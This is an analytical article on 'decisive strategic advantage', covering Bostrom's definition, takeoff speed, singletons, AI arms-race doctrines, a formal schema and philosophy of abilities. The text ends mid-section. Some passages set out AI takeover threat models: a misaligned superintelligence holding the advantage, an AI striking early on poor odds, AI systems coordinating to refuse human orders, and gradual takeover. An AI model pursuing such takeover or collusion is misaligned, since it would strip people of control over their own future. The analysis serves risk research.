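# Decisive strategic advantage: being able to take over the world, choosing to, and points of no return

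## Where the idea comes from

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over everyone else so large that its holder could take over the world. The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes it as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" complete world domination. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build an AI far more intelligent than any human would get far enough ahead to dictate the future, or whether many such projects would advance together, with none able to impose its will on the rest.

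Decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defined it, is an ability, so an actor can have it without ever using it, as the United States perhaps did while it alone had nuclear weapons. The actor may be a state, a company, a small group of people or an AI system. A takeover, by contrast, is the event in which an actor gains control of the world against the will, or without the consent, of those who held power before.

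Bostrom also distinguished the people who build the winning system from the people who control it. The advantage belongs to those whose wishes the system would carry out. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Its scientists answered to the American military, which answered to a government accountable to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults at the time. A small team might build a superintelligent system on behalf of a large public, or a very large company might build one that a handful of people command.

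### Superintelligence and takeoff

Bostrom uses *superintelligence* for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes it as a system about as capable as a human across a wide range of domains.

The usual argument for expecting machines that surpass people to lead to still more capable ones goes back to the mathematician Irving John Good, who set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and opened his essay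 with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage.

Bostrom turned Good's argument into a rough equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

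Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it, that is, how much effort each further gain costs. Nobody has units for these quantities, and Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative, but a few simple cases show what the disagreement is about. Write *I* for the system's intelligence. As long as human engineers supply a steady effort and recalcitrance stays constant, *I* rises by the same amount each month. At some point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. Suppose that the effort from then on is proportional to *I*:

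- If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, because the easy improvements run out, the two effects cancel and growth is only linear.
- If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to *I*, the rate of change is proportional to *I*², and growth outpaces any exponential until it meets some physical limit.

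So a machine's ability to improve itself is not enough. It must also get better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find, and whether it would is an empirical question that the equation does not settle.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to weeks, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or more. A takeoff lasting years is now commonly called slow.

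The speed matters because it affects how many projects are in takeoff at the same time. If the process takes days, the first project will almost certainly have finished before the second begins. If it takes decades, several projects can go through it at once, all gaining enormously but none gaining an overwhelming lead. In a moderate takeoff, either outcome is possible. Bostrom conceded that no change of this size had ever happened in hours or weeks, but he still thought an explosive takeoff more likely than a slow one, mainly because of the feedback that begins around the crossover.

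Readers questioned Bostrom on this as soon as the book came out. In *Superintelligence 7*, written for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) asked why intelligence should explode when money, which people also invest to get more of, grows at a steady rate. One participant replied that a mind working on its own design is a new field of investment, and that modern growth would itself look explosive to someone from a premodern economy. That is a fair reason to expect growth to speed up, but not to expect a single project to capture it. Grace also argued that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of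 the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional among technologies.

### The singleton

Nine years before the book, Bostrom described what might come after such a lead. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

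In other respects the concept is very broad. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. Bostrom even counts a moral code that spreads to everyone, enforces itself and coordinates behaviour worldwide. A singleton can contain any number of people with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races.

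Whether a singleton would be desirable depends on what it would be like. Today, if a state adopts ruinous policies, other states may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or show its people a better model. Under a bad singleton, there would be no independent states to do this, and Bostrom thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make such a singleton perpetually stable. He also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. The trend is real, but it has not yet produced a singleton. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which he names as the most ambitious attempts at limited world government, both left their members sovereign.

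A DSA is one route to a singleton, since its holder could use its technological superiority to stop anyone else from catching up. But neither implies the other. States could form a singleton by agreement even if none of them had ever been able to dominate the rest, and a holder that declined to use its advantage would leave the world as divided as before. In the 2005 paper, Bostrom lists the danger, among others, that a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. He suggests a singleton set up beforehand as a possible remedy, because it could distribute the benefits more equally.

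The holder might also be the AI system itself. A *misaligned* AI pursues goals other than those its operators intended, and the alignment problem is the technical problem of preventing this. Misalignment alone gives a system no power, so a weak misaligned system is mostly a faulty product. If a system were both misaligned and superintelligent, however, the company that built it might own the computers but not hold the advantage, because the system would no longer be carrying out the company's wishes. Good meant his condition about docility to exclude this case.

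### From AI theory to rivalry between states

For about ten years, the phrase was used mainly by people who study the risks of advanced AI. The July 2023 version of the page on *Decisive strategic advantage* at the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, lists four recommended works: Bostrom's chapter, Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), and two online essays from 2019, one by Christiano and one by Daniel Kokotajlo.

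The idea reached a much wider audience in 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched it alongside an investment fund for AGI, so he had a financial stake in the forecast. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will completely dominate those who lack it, and that the contest is between an American-led alliance of democracies and China.

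Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to entrench, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, in which case a lead of one to three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a lead of only months could be enough.

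The Gulf War shows that technology can decide a war, but not that it can let one country dominate a nuclear power, let alone every country at once. The coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait but left the Iraqi government in power, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Aschenbrenner recognises this and conjectures that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, stealthy drones the size of mice could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remains. No state has attempted anything like this. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow such a programme, but he does not think the advantage depends on anything so exotic.

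Aschenbrenner's own phrase is "decisive military advantage". Others have used Bostrom's term, as in the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, which says superintelligence would confer "a decisive strategic advantage militarily". The two are not equivalent, because a state can be able to defeat its main rival and still be unable to rule the world. Aschenbrenner also does not propose that the United States should rule the world. He wants the democracies to build a lead of about two years, use some of it to make the technology safe, and then, once it is clear that they will win, offer China and other adversaries a deal. The adversaries would accept rules against the spread of superintelligence, and in return they would get a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference.

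Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, treat this way of thinking as a school with several members, which they call the dominance doctrine. In their reconstruction, AI systems take over AI research, so that progress feeds on itself and even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences. This lets it neutralise its opponents with few resources and little risk, stop all other AI programmes by force or threat, and maintain an order that nobody can challenge. They use Bostrom's term, decisive strategic advantage, for the position that makes all this possible. They contrast the dominance doctrine with an extinction doctrine, in which humanity loses control of superintelligence, and a replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over much human work without overturning economics or geopolitics.

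The statements they collect as examples of the dominance doctrine vary widely in strength. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that democracies may be able to turn AI superiority into a "durable advantage" that keeps autocracies from undermining or conquering them. The label "dominance" somewhat obscures the fact that a person can hold Amodei's view without believing that anybody will be able to take over the world.

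In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Amadori and colleagues report that supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines both expect a superintelligence to escape human control if its makers have not solved the alignment problem. They disagree about how likely that is, with the dominance camp more optimistic that somebody will solve the problem in time. The paper also raises a difficulty that talk of nations tends to obscure. If a state wins the race, whoever actually controls the system inside that state could use it to overthrow the state's own institutions, for example through a backdoor inserted by an engineer, and would then hold the advantage instead of the state.

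Military writers have also taken up the race to AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that the armed forces should help the "Free World" win it while averting the existential risks that any winner would still face. Bostrom had imagined a project, perhaps a small one, or its AI holding the advantage. Writing of this kind gives it to a bloc of states and treats it as something governments should hurry to obtain.

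Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one. Could an actor take over the world, given what it has and what everyone else could do to stop it? Would it do so if it could? When would it become too late for others to prevent a takeover? That point may come long before the takeover itself.

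## What it means to be able to take over the world

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a level of advantage "sufficient" for world domination, but people can accept this definition and mean different things by it. It leaves open whether success must be certain or only fairly likely, whether the holder could lose most of its cities in the process, and whether it must then rule forever or only for a year. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about weapons and computers but disagree about whether AI could give anyone a DSA, simply because they differ over what counts as one.

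### Relative to everyone else

Whether an actor has a DSA depends on the state of the rest of the world at the time, as well as on the actor. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Similarly, Sotala writes in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that how skilled an AI would have to be with biological weapons to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's defences are. So an actor can lose a DSA without becoming weaker, if others catch up or learn to protect themselves.

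For the same reason, reaching superintelligence first may give little advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that rival states could keep rough parity if superintelligence raised military power only gradually, as Bostrom concluded about rival projects in a slow takeoff. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities. China is unlikely to lose its standing if its systems always stay nearly as good.

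"Everyone else" includes alliances, so a state that could defeat any other state singly might still lose to several at once. What the others know also matters. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first in a series of blog posts on possible routes to a DSA, distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when everybody knows about them, from covert ones, which work only while they stay secret. A nuclear arsenal is a public capability. If an AI company hid a swarm of armed drones from its own government, that capability would be covert, and the company would lose its advantage once the government found out, even if the drones still worked.

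Others will also react while the actor is preparing. Katzke and Futerman note that if it becomes clear early on that a project will end in military dominance, other states can attack it or coerce its owners before it gets there. A project that could dominate the world if nobody reacted might therefore have no DSA.

The definition doesn't require superintelligence either. Sotala argues that an AI would need only the abilities required for a takeover, which he calls crucial capabilities. He looks mainly at social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He uses this argument to answer critics who say that superintelligence is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions. A system could be mediocre in most of them and still be dangerous if it were good enough in the few that mattered.

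### Reliability

No plan for taking over the world is certain to work, so anyone who says an actor is able to do it must decide, at least tacitly, how likely success has to be. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues that most leaders would not try to disarm a nuclear power in one strike unless they were completely certain of success, and that even a strike that was 95 per cent effective would leave the enemy able to do enormous damage.

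That 95 per cent is a share of the enemy's weapons, not a chance of winning. Suppose the enemy has 400 warheads. A strike that is sure to destroy 95 per cent of them leaves 20. A strike with a 95 per cent chance of destroying all 400 and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none also leaves 20 on average, but the attacker escapes unharmed 19 times out of 20. A leader might accept the gamble but not the certain loss of several cities, or the reverse, so the chance of success and the damage the attacker would suffer need separate terms.

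Sotala describes circumstances in which an AI would act on much worse odds. Imagine two AI systems, each able to gain a DSA if it prepares for long enough. Preparing improves a system's chances but gives the other time to move first. Suppose one of them has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding if it strikes today and an 80 per cent chance if it strikes in a year, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the other will strike and win in the meantime. Waiting then gives it an overall chance of 8 per cent, so it does better to strike today. It does not have a DSA in the ordinary sense, because it will probably fail. A takeover attempt is therefore poor evidence that whoever made it had a DSA.

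### Cost

Bostrom's definition doesn't limit how much an actor may lose in winning, but several later writers add a limit. In Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state has a DSA if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering "unacceptable damage in return". How much damage is unacceptable depends on the actor. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian regimes and countries already at war may be more willing than others to lose a city or two.

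Harm to other people can also matter to the holder. In *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz interprets advocates of an American race to superintelligence as wanting the United States to be able to impose its values on other countries lastingly and at "acceptable moral costs". He doubts that being far stronger is enough for this. He argues that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being stronger than its opponents by every measure. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, at most a few hundred people with stone-age tools, have met visitors with violence and remain outside anyone's effective rule.

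These examples are better evidence of what sacrifices conquest requires and how long it lasts than of the power to conquer. American-led forces drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001 and Saddam Hussein in about three weeks in 2003. But they could not keep the kind of government they wanted in place without greater sacrifices than the American public would accept. India could certainly occupy North Sentinel, but it would have to kill or terrorise the islanders to do so, and it has almost nothing to gain, as Mateusz partly concedes. A conqueror that did not care how many people it killed would not face the same obstacle.

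The harm caused by a takeover also depends on the plan, even when the weapons are the same. Pimpale compares a state that openly builds up an overwhelming force with one that prepares a surprise attack. Rivals who see the build-up have time to develop countermeasures, but they might also surrender without a fight. A surprise attack denies them that time, but it requires fighting a war, with all its deaths and the risk that a retaliatory missile gets through.

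### Duration

Control has to last to count as domination. The Forum's page suggests that domination may require the holder to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adopts the most demanding definition, from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, in which a DSA is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely.

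Patell and Guest also write that America's adversaries might expect an American DSA to be temporary, because they would eventually catch up. This can be consistent with the word "indefinitely", which describes how long the control would last rather than how long an actor has the ability to take it. A state might have two years in which it could establish permanent rule, not do so, and never have the chance again.

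Preparation time is another difficulty. If a plan can begin with ten years of research, then any actor that will be able to take over in ten years already counts as able to do so today, and the term is no longer useful. Mateusz distinguishes the claim that some AI technology would give a superpower a DSA from the claim that the United States could actually build it in present conditions and soon enough to justify the investment. People often conflate the two claims, and both can be true of a country that has no DSA now. For each route he examines, Pimpale asks how long the actor would have to control the AI system before it could succeed. A rogue employee might have a DSA if a few hours were enough, but if success takes several years, the holder would probably have to be a government or something equally secure.

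### The holder

Any actor that can adopt a plan and carry it out can hold a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). In Pimpale's example, several countries sign an enforceable treaty that sets up one international AI project and punishes any state that defects. The collective leadership of those countries gains a DSA without fighting.

If a country holds the advantage, it still matters who within the country controls the AI system. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give whoever controls it unprecedented power at home, so a plan to make one country dominant might leave most of its citizens with no say.

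### A schema

The pieces fit together as follows:

Actor A has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) at time t if there is a plan A could follow at t that would, with probability at least p, let A control the world for at least a period T, with losses to A of at most c.

It is sometimes convenient to have this in a form that allows comparison. Consider every plan that A could begin at time t, and let V(c, T) be the best probability that any of them offers of gaining control for at least T at a cost of no more than c. Then A has a DSA if

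V(c, T) ≥ p

Requiring longer control or allowing fewer losses can lower V but never raise it, because some outcomes that counted as success no longer do. An actor that has a DSA under strict requirements therefore also has one under looser requirements, but the reverse is often false.

The formula leaves out the harm from a failed attempt. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding without losses and a 10 per cent chance of failing and losing a hundred cities. It satisfies the formula with p at 90 per cent and c at zero, though no sane government would want to try it. Patell and Guest instead refer to bringing the *expected* harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. Expected harm is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probability, which here is ten cities. A careful user of the term would limit the expected harm as well as the losses from a successful attempt.

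Suppose that a state's best plan would give it a 60 per cent chance of ruling the world for twenty years, at the cost of two of its own cities. This isn't a DSA on Coates's definition, because twenty years is not indefinite. Winter-Levy and Lalwani would point out that no sensible leader would try the plan. A gambler who thinks twenty years is plenty of time to make that rule permanent would say the state does have a DSA. They could all agree on the probability, the cities and the years, and no further fact would settle their disagreement.

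Some published disagreement is of this kind. Patell and Guest report Coates's conclusion that sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to yield a DSA, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be decisive. They could both be right, because Coates is considering whether a state could get its way in every domain forever, while Aschenbrenner is considering whether it could defeat its rivals' armed forces and then offer them terms.

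Mateusz's position also makes more sense with the parameters written out. He is sceptical that the United States could gain a DSA in any useful period, yet he says that AI might still take over or badly destabilise civilisation. A government that wants to spread its values needs a plan that does no more harm than it can morally accept. An AI with no concern for human life would not have that limit, so it might have a workable plan even if the government had none.

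People who agree on the settings p, c and T can still disagree about whether new sensors could find every submarine, because the answer depends on the oceans, not on those settings.

### Rival definitions

Katzke and Futerman use Aschenbrenner's phrase *decisive military advantage* to mean decisive military superiority over states that lack superintelligence. They give two conditions for it. Superintelligence must bring a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, so that others cannot keep pace or intervene in time. It must also undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. They expect a smaller advantage from a technology that spreads gradually through whole economies, as in the Industrial Revolution, because the leader's rivals would be adopting it too.

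Because of the condition about deterrents, their concept allows the winning side only small losses. They grant that the United States might win an all-out war with China today. But it holds back because it will not risk losing a major city, so by their definition it has no decisive military advantage. In other respects the concept is looser than Bostrom's, since it requires only defeating a rival rather than ruling the world. Mateusz nevertheless treats the phrases that advocates of a race use, including Amodei's "robust military superiority", as equivalent to Bostrom's term.

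*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the military advantages that AI might bring into two tiers. A state with *subnuclear dominance* can project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear deterrents still work. It might gain this dominance through new kinds of drone, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a *strategic monopoly* overturns the nuclear balance itself and has its rivals at its mercy. It might do this with a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, a way to locate every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops the enemy's remaining missiles.

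A strategic monopoly comes close to a DSA in Bostrom's sense. Subnuclear dominance could change the course of a war or force a rival to back down on almost anything short of its survival. It would be a DSA only if the holder were prepared to accept nuclear retaliation, or if nobody outside the holder's control had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore describe a range in which one state can be far stronger than all others and still have to leave its main rivals alone.

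Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too broad to test against particular weapons and proposes a narrower one. An actor has a DSA if it can, on its own, stop all others from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues to advance. The actor must also be one that might plausibly be willing to do this, so the definition covers willingness as well as ability. Pimpale reasons that such an actor would pull further ahead every year and eventually dominate, even if AI progress were slow. That is plausible, but a state that used its veto over technology for nothing else would leave other countries to set taxes, pass laws and conduct their disputes as before. An actor that meets Pimpale's definition could dependably go on to dominate the world, but it might not.

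Sotala's *major strategic advantage* (MSA) differs most from the others because it concerns harm instead of control. An actor has an MSA if its advantages are large enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe, meaning serious harm to people's well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. Sotala introduced the term because an AI that acts too early and loses could still kill hundreds of millions of people, a danger that someone watching only for a DSA would miss.

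Some people already have an MSA. Sotala notes that whoever is authorised to use a great power's nuclear arsenal could start a third world war with no more than human intelligence. One actor's MSA can also help another gain a DSA. Sotala worries about "global turbulence", a period in which institutions are under strain and coordination is harder, so that the next AI project to escape control does more damage. Since a DSA is relative to the world's defences, a failed attack that wrecked them would make a DSA easier for the next actor to gain.

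| Term | What the holder could do | Limit on cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA (Bostrom) | Dominate the whole world | None stated | None stated |
| DSA (Coates) | Get its way across all levers of power | None in the definition itself | Indefinite |
| DSA as a veto over technology | Stop rivals from developing stronger technology | Whatever the actor might plausibly be willing to bear | Permanent |
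| Decisive military advantage | Defeat states that lack superintelligence | Low enough that retaliation no longer deters | None stated |
| Strategic monopoly | Decide the fate of rival states | The nuclear balance no longer protects rivals | None stated |
| Subnuclear dominance | Subdue rivals without threatening their nuclear deterrents | Must avoid nuclear retaliation | None stated |
| MSA | Cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths | None stated | Does not apply |

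None of these definitions gives a figure for p. Yet a writer who assumes a 51 per cent chance and one who assumes 99 per cent will reach different conclusions about almost any proposed weapon.

### Hard cases

**Destructive power without control.** Someone with a doomsday device has an MSA but no DSA, because using the device would not give them control. They could threaten to kill everyone unless they were obeyed. That might be enough to stop an invasion, but it would be a poor way to govern the world, for example to collect taxes in every country. Other people would have to believe that the holder would carry out a threat that also killed the holder, and keep believing it for as long as the control was to last. A second person with a doomsday device could also make the opposite demand.

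The distinction between the power to destroy and the power to take over is less clear if some people survive. Pimpale imagines a biological weapon that kills 99 per cent of people and spares a chosen few who are immune. A terrorist group might regard this as a route to power, while a democracy would never consider it. An AI that could maintain its own power supply and machinery would not need any human survivors, so killing everybody would be one way for it to take over. But if it depended on people to keep the electricity running, the same attack would shut it down too. So whether an AI's power to destroy amounts to a DSA depends partly on how long it could operate without human labour.

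**An actor that can win only with ruinous losses.** Mateusz calls this kind of lead "sub-DSA". In his example, the United States is strong enough to eventually defeat all the BRICS countries, which include China and Russia, but would suffer sizeable losses. Bostrom's wording would count this as a DSA if the victory amounted to world domination. The definitions that limit the actor's losses would probably exclude it. Even someone who cares only about power has a good reason to keep that limit, because a victor that has lost its ports, factories and much of its army may be unable to stay in control for long.

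**An actor that does not know it could win.** A plan should count as open to an actor only if the actor could find it and recognise its worth in the time available. Without this condition, the definition would be too broad to be useful. Anybody with a keyboard would count as able to design a superweapon, because some sequence of keystrokes would type out the design, just as anybody could open any combination lock, because some sequence of numbers would work. A government that owned the right AI system but had no idea what to ask it for would not yet have a DSA.

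An actor can also know the plan but misjudge its chances, and this is probably common. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that nobody can rehearse a first strike or a malicious software campaign against the real target, which makes confidence almost impossible. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that systems which excel in controlled settings often fail catastrophically against an opponent. An actor that put its chances at one in five but would have won still had a DSA, though it might never have found out.

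The schema's p has to be the actual chance of success, given the weapons and the opposition. The actor's own estimate is a separate quantity, which matters for predicting its behaviour. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that an AI will attempt a takeover only if it believes the plan has a realistic chance of success, and that its beliefs about this are reasonably accurate. The second assumption may be optimistic for a system planning something that has never happened. Other people's estimates matter too. Patell and Guest observe that an American DSA may turn out to be technically impossible, but that a rival could still take extreme measures to prevent it.

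**Many AI systems might be able to take over only by acting together.** Most accounts of AI takeover focus on one system. *The polarity problem* calls a scenario unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do, by cooperating or competing. It suggests that a unipolar outcome seems more likely at first, because any system with enough power would use it to stop others from gaining as much. But it might also be that no system ever gets that far ahead, while a thousand of them together could overpower every human institution.

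The schema allows A to be a group, but a group has a DSA only if its members can coordinate. They have to agree on a plan without being discovered, and they have to expect that enough of the others will do their part. Without this condition, the world's soldiers would have a DSA, because together they could easily overpower all its civilians. They don't meet the condition because they belong to different armies and have no way to agree on such a plan or to trust one another to carry it out.

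Whether a group of AI systems could take over together may depend on where the systems come from. A thousand copies of one model that shared the same goals might need very little negotiation. Systems that came from rival companies and had different goals would have to strike a bargain, and any one of them might do better by reporting the others to the authorities. The group would also have to hold together after taking over. If its members turned on each other a month later, their control would end then, unless one of them defeated the others and kept it.

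A group can have a DSA even if no member has one. An engineer could test each system by itself, correctly conclude that it was too weak to take over anything, and learn little about the danger from the group. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the gradual takeover", corporations, governments and individuals hand over one function after another to various AI systems, until people depend on the systems and the systems make all the decisions. He classes this as an MSA, although it ends with AI systems in charge. Whether the systems have a DSA in this scenario depends on whether they could agree to refuse human orders. People might lose control to them without any such agreement or plan.

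### A threshold or a matter of degree

The quantities in the schema vary continuously, so an actor's position is a matter of degree, and there is a threshold only once someone fixes p, c and T. Actors also can't all be ranked on a single scale. If one state has a 90 per cent chance of ruling for ten years and another has a 50 per cent chance of ruling for ever, neither is plainly closer to a DSA. A full description of a state's position would give the whole function V, which is the state's best odds for every combination of cost and duration.

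Still, the function may be steep in places. Suppose a state that can destroy half of its nuclear rivals' missiles learns to destroy 95 per cent of them. This is a huge technical advance, but if the state will not accept the loss of even a few cities, its chance of gaining control with acceptable losses barely improves. Most of the improvement comes with the last few missiles. A similar jump could occur when the members of a group become able to trust one another, or when an AI no longer needs people to run its power stations. Where the function is steep, a small further gain could turn a hopeless plan into a promising one, and neither the actor nor its rivals could be sure beforehand where the steep part began.

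## From being able to choosing

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) may never take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo explains why in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), which corrects an essay he wrote two years earlier. The holder may be "too cautious or too ethical to try", or it may try and fail through bad luck.

Pimpale disagrees, at least when judging which technologies could give someone a DSA. Many actors dislike risk, and some have moral or political constraints. A method that an actor would never use, even in retaliation, "can hardly count as a DSA" for that actor. Pimpale's definition therefore requires plausible political will as well as ability.

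The two views agree about most holders, because plausible will is a weak condition. A government that is too cautious to act today but might well act in a crisis would meet it. The views disagree only about an actor that would never use the method. Pimpale's example of a biological weapon that a democracy would never use is a poor test of this disagreement. The weapon would kill nearly all the democracy's own citizens, so any definition that limits the holder's losses already excludes it. A better test is a weapon that would spare the holder's population and kill hundreds of millions of people abroad. If a democracy had this weapon, but nobody with a realistic chance of leading it would ever order its use, Kokotajlo would say that the democracy has a DSA, and Pimpale would say that it does not.

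### What it takes to be able

Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether people can do things that they could never bring themselves to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) starts with the best-known theory, the conditional analysis, a version of which goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. On this theory, a person is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Applied to takeovers, the theory favours Kokotajlo's view, because an actor's ability depends only on what would happen if it tried, however unlikely it is to try.

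Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample supports Pimpale. Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls, to which he has a pathological aversion, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take a red one, he would succeed, so by the conditional analysis he is able to. But he cannot choose to. It seems wrong to say that he is able to take one, so psychological obstacles can remove an ability just as physical ones can.

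Lehrer's case helps Pimpale less than it appears to, because refusing on principle is unlike having a phobia. A government that refuses to kill hundreds of millions of people has usually weighed the act and rejected it. If it would order the killing to prevent its own country's destruction, it was able to give the order all along and lacked a sufficient reason. Only a government that could not give the order for any reason would fit Lehrer's case, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell which kind of government they were dealing with.

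In a later version of the theory, published in 2017, Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that a person is able to do something if there is some "practically available" action that would achieve it if they tried. This resembles the earlier definition of a DSA, which requires a plan that the actor could follow. But they do not say what makes an action practically available, and this is where Kokotajlo and Pimpale disagree. Both could accept that a plan would work and still disagree about whether it is available to a government that would never adopt it.

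Luck is also a problem for the conditional analysis. A good golfer who misses an easy putt was presumably still able to make it. Anthony Kenny described the opposite case, a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime but can't hit it on purpose. Kokotajlo's unlucky holder is like the golfer, and a conqueror who wins against enormous odds is like the darts player. So the outcome of a takeover attempt doesn't prove whether the actor had a DSA.

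Romy Jaster's "success view" handles both cases. On this view, someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to act, so the golfer has the ability and the darts player does not. For a takeover, that proportion corresponds to the probability *p* in the earlier schema, and philosophers have not fixed how high it must be either. Because the view considers only situations in which the actor intends to act, it still does not explain what is wrong with saying that Lehrer can take a red sweet. Other accounts replace "would succeed" with "is disposed to succeed", but Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, conclude that these share some of the difficulties of the conditional analysis.

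Distinguishing general from specific abilities also helps with predictions. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is standing at the line with a racquet and a ball. Similarly, a state whose engineers know how to build an overwhelming weapon but haven't built it has only a general ability. A DSA at a particular time is a specific ability, because the rest of the world needs to know what the actor could do from its present position.

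In another of Kenny's examples, he can pick a card from a face-down pack on request, and it is certain to be red or black, but he cannot pick a red card on request or a black one. Similarly, an actor might be able to wreck the balance of power so thoroughly that either it or its main rival would end up ruling the world, without being able to determine which. Such an actor would be dangerous but would not have a DSA.

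These cases show that unwillingness can sometimes amount to inability, but they do not justify adding willingness to the definition in general. Willingness can change much faster than ability. An election, a war or a theft could put the same AI system under someone with fewer scruples, and a neighbouring state that had considered the system harmless because of its owner's character would have no time to respond. Pimpale's condition is useful for judging which weapons a particular kind of actor is likely to pursue. For other purposes, it is clearer to describe ability and willingness separately.

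### Leaders who need other people

The discussion so far has treated the actor as having one mind, but a state or a company consists of people who may refuse to do what its leader wants. If a president orders the army to seize power and the soldiers could do it but choose to stay in their barracks, the president has tried and failed. The president was therefore unable to seize power, while the state was able but unwilling.

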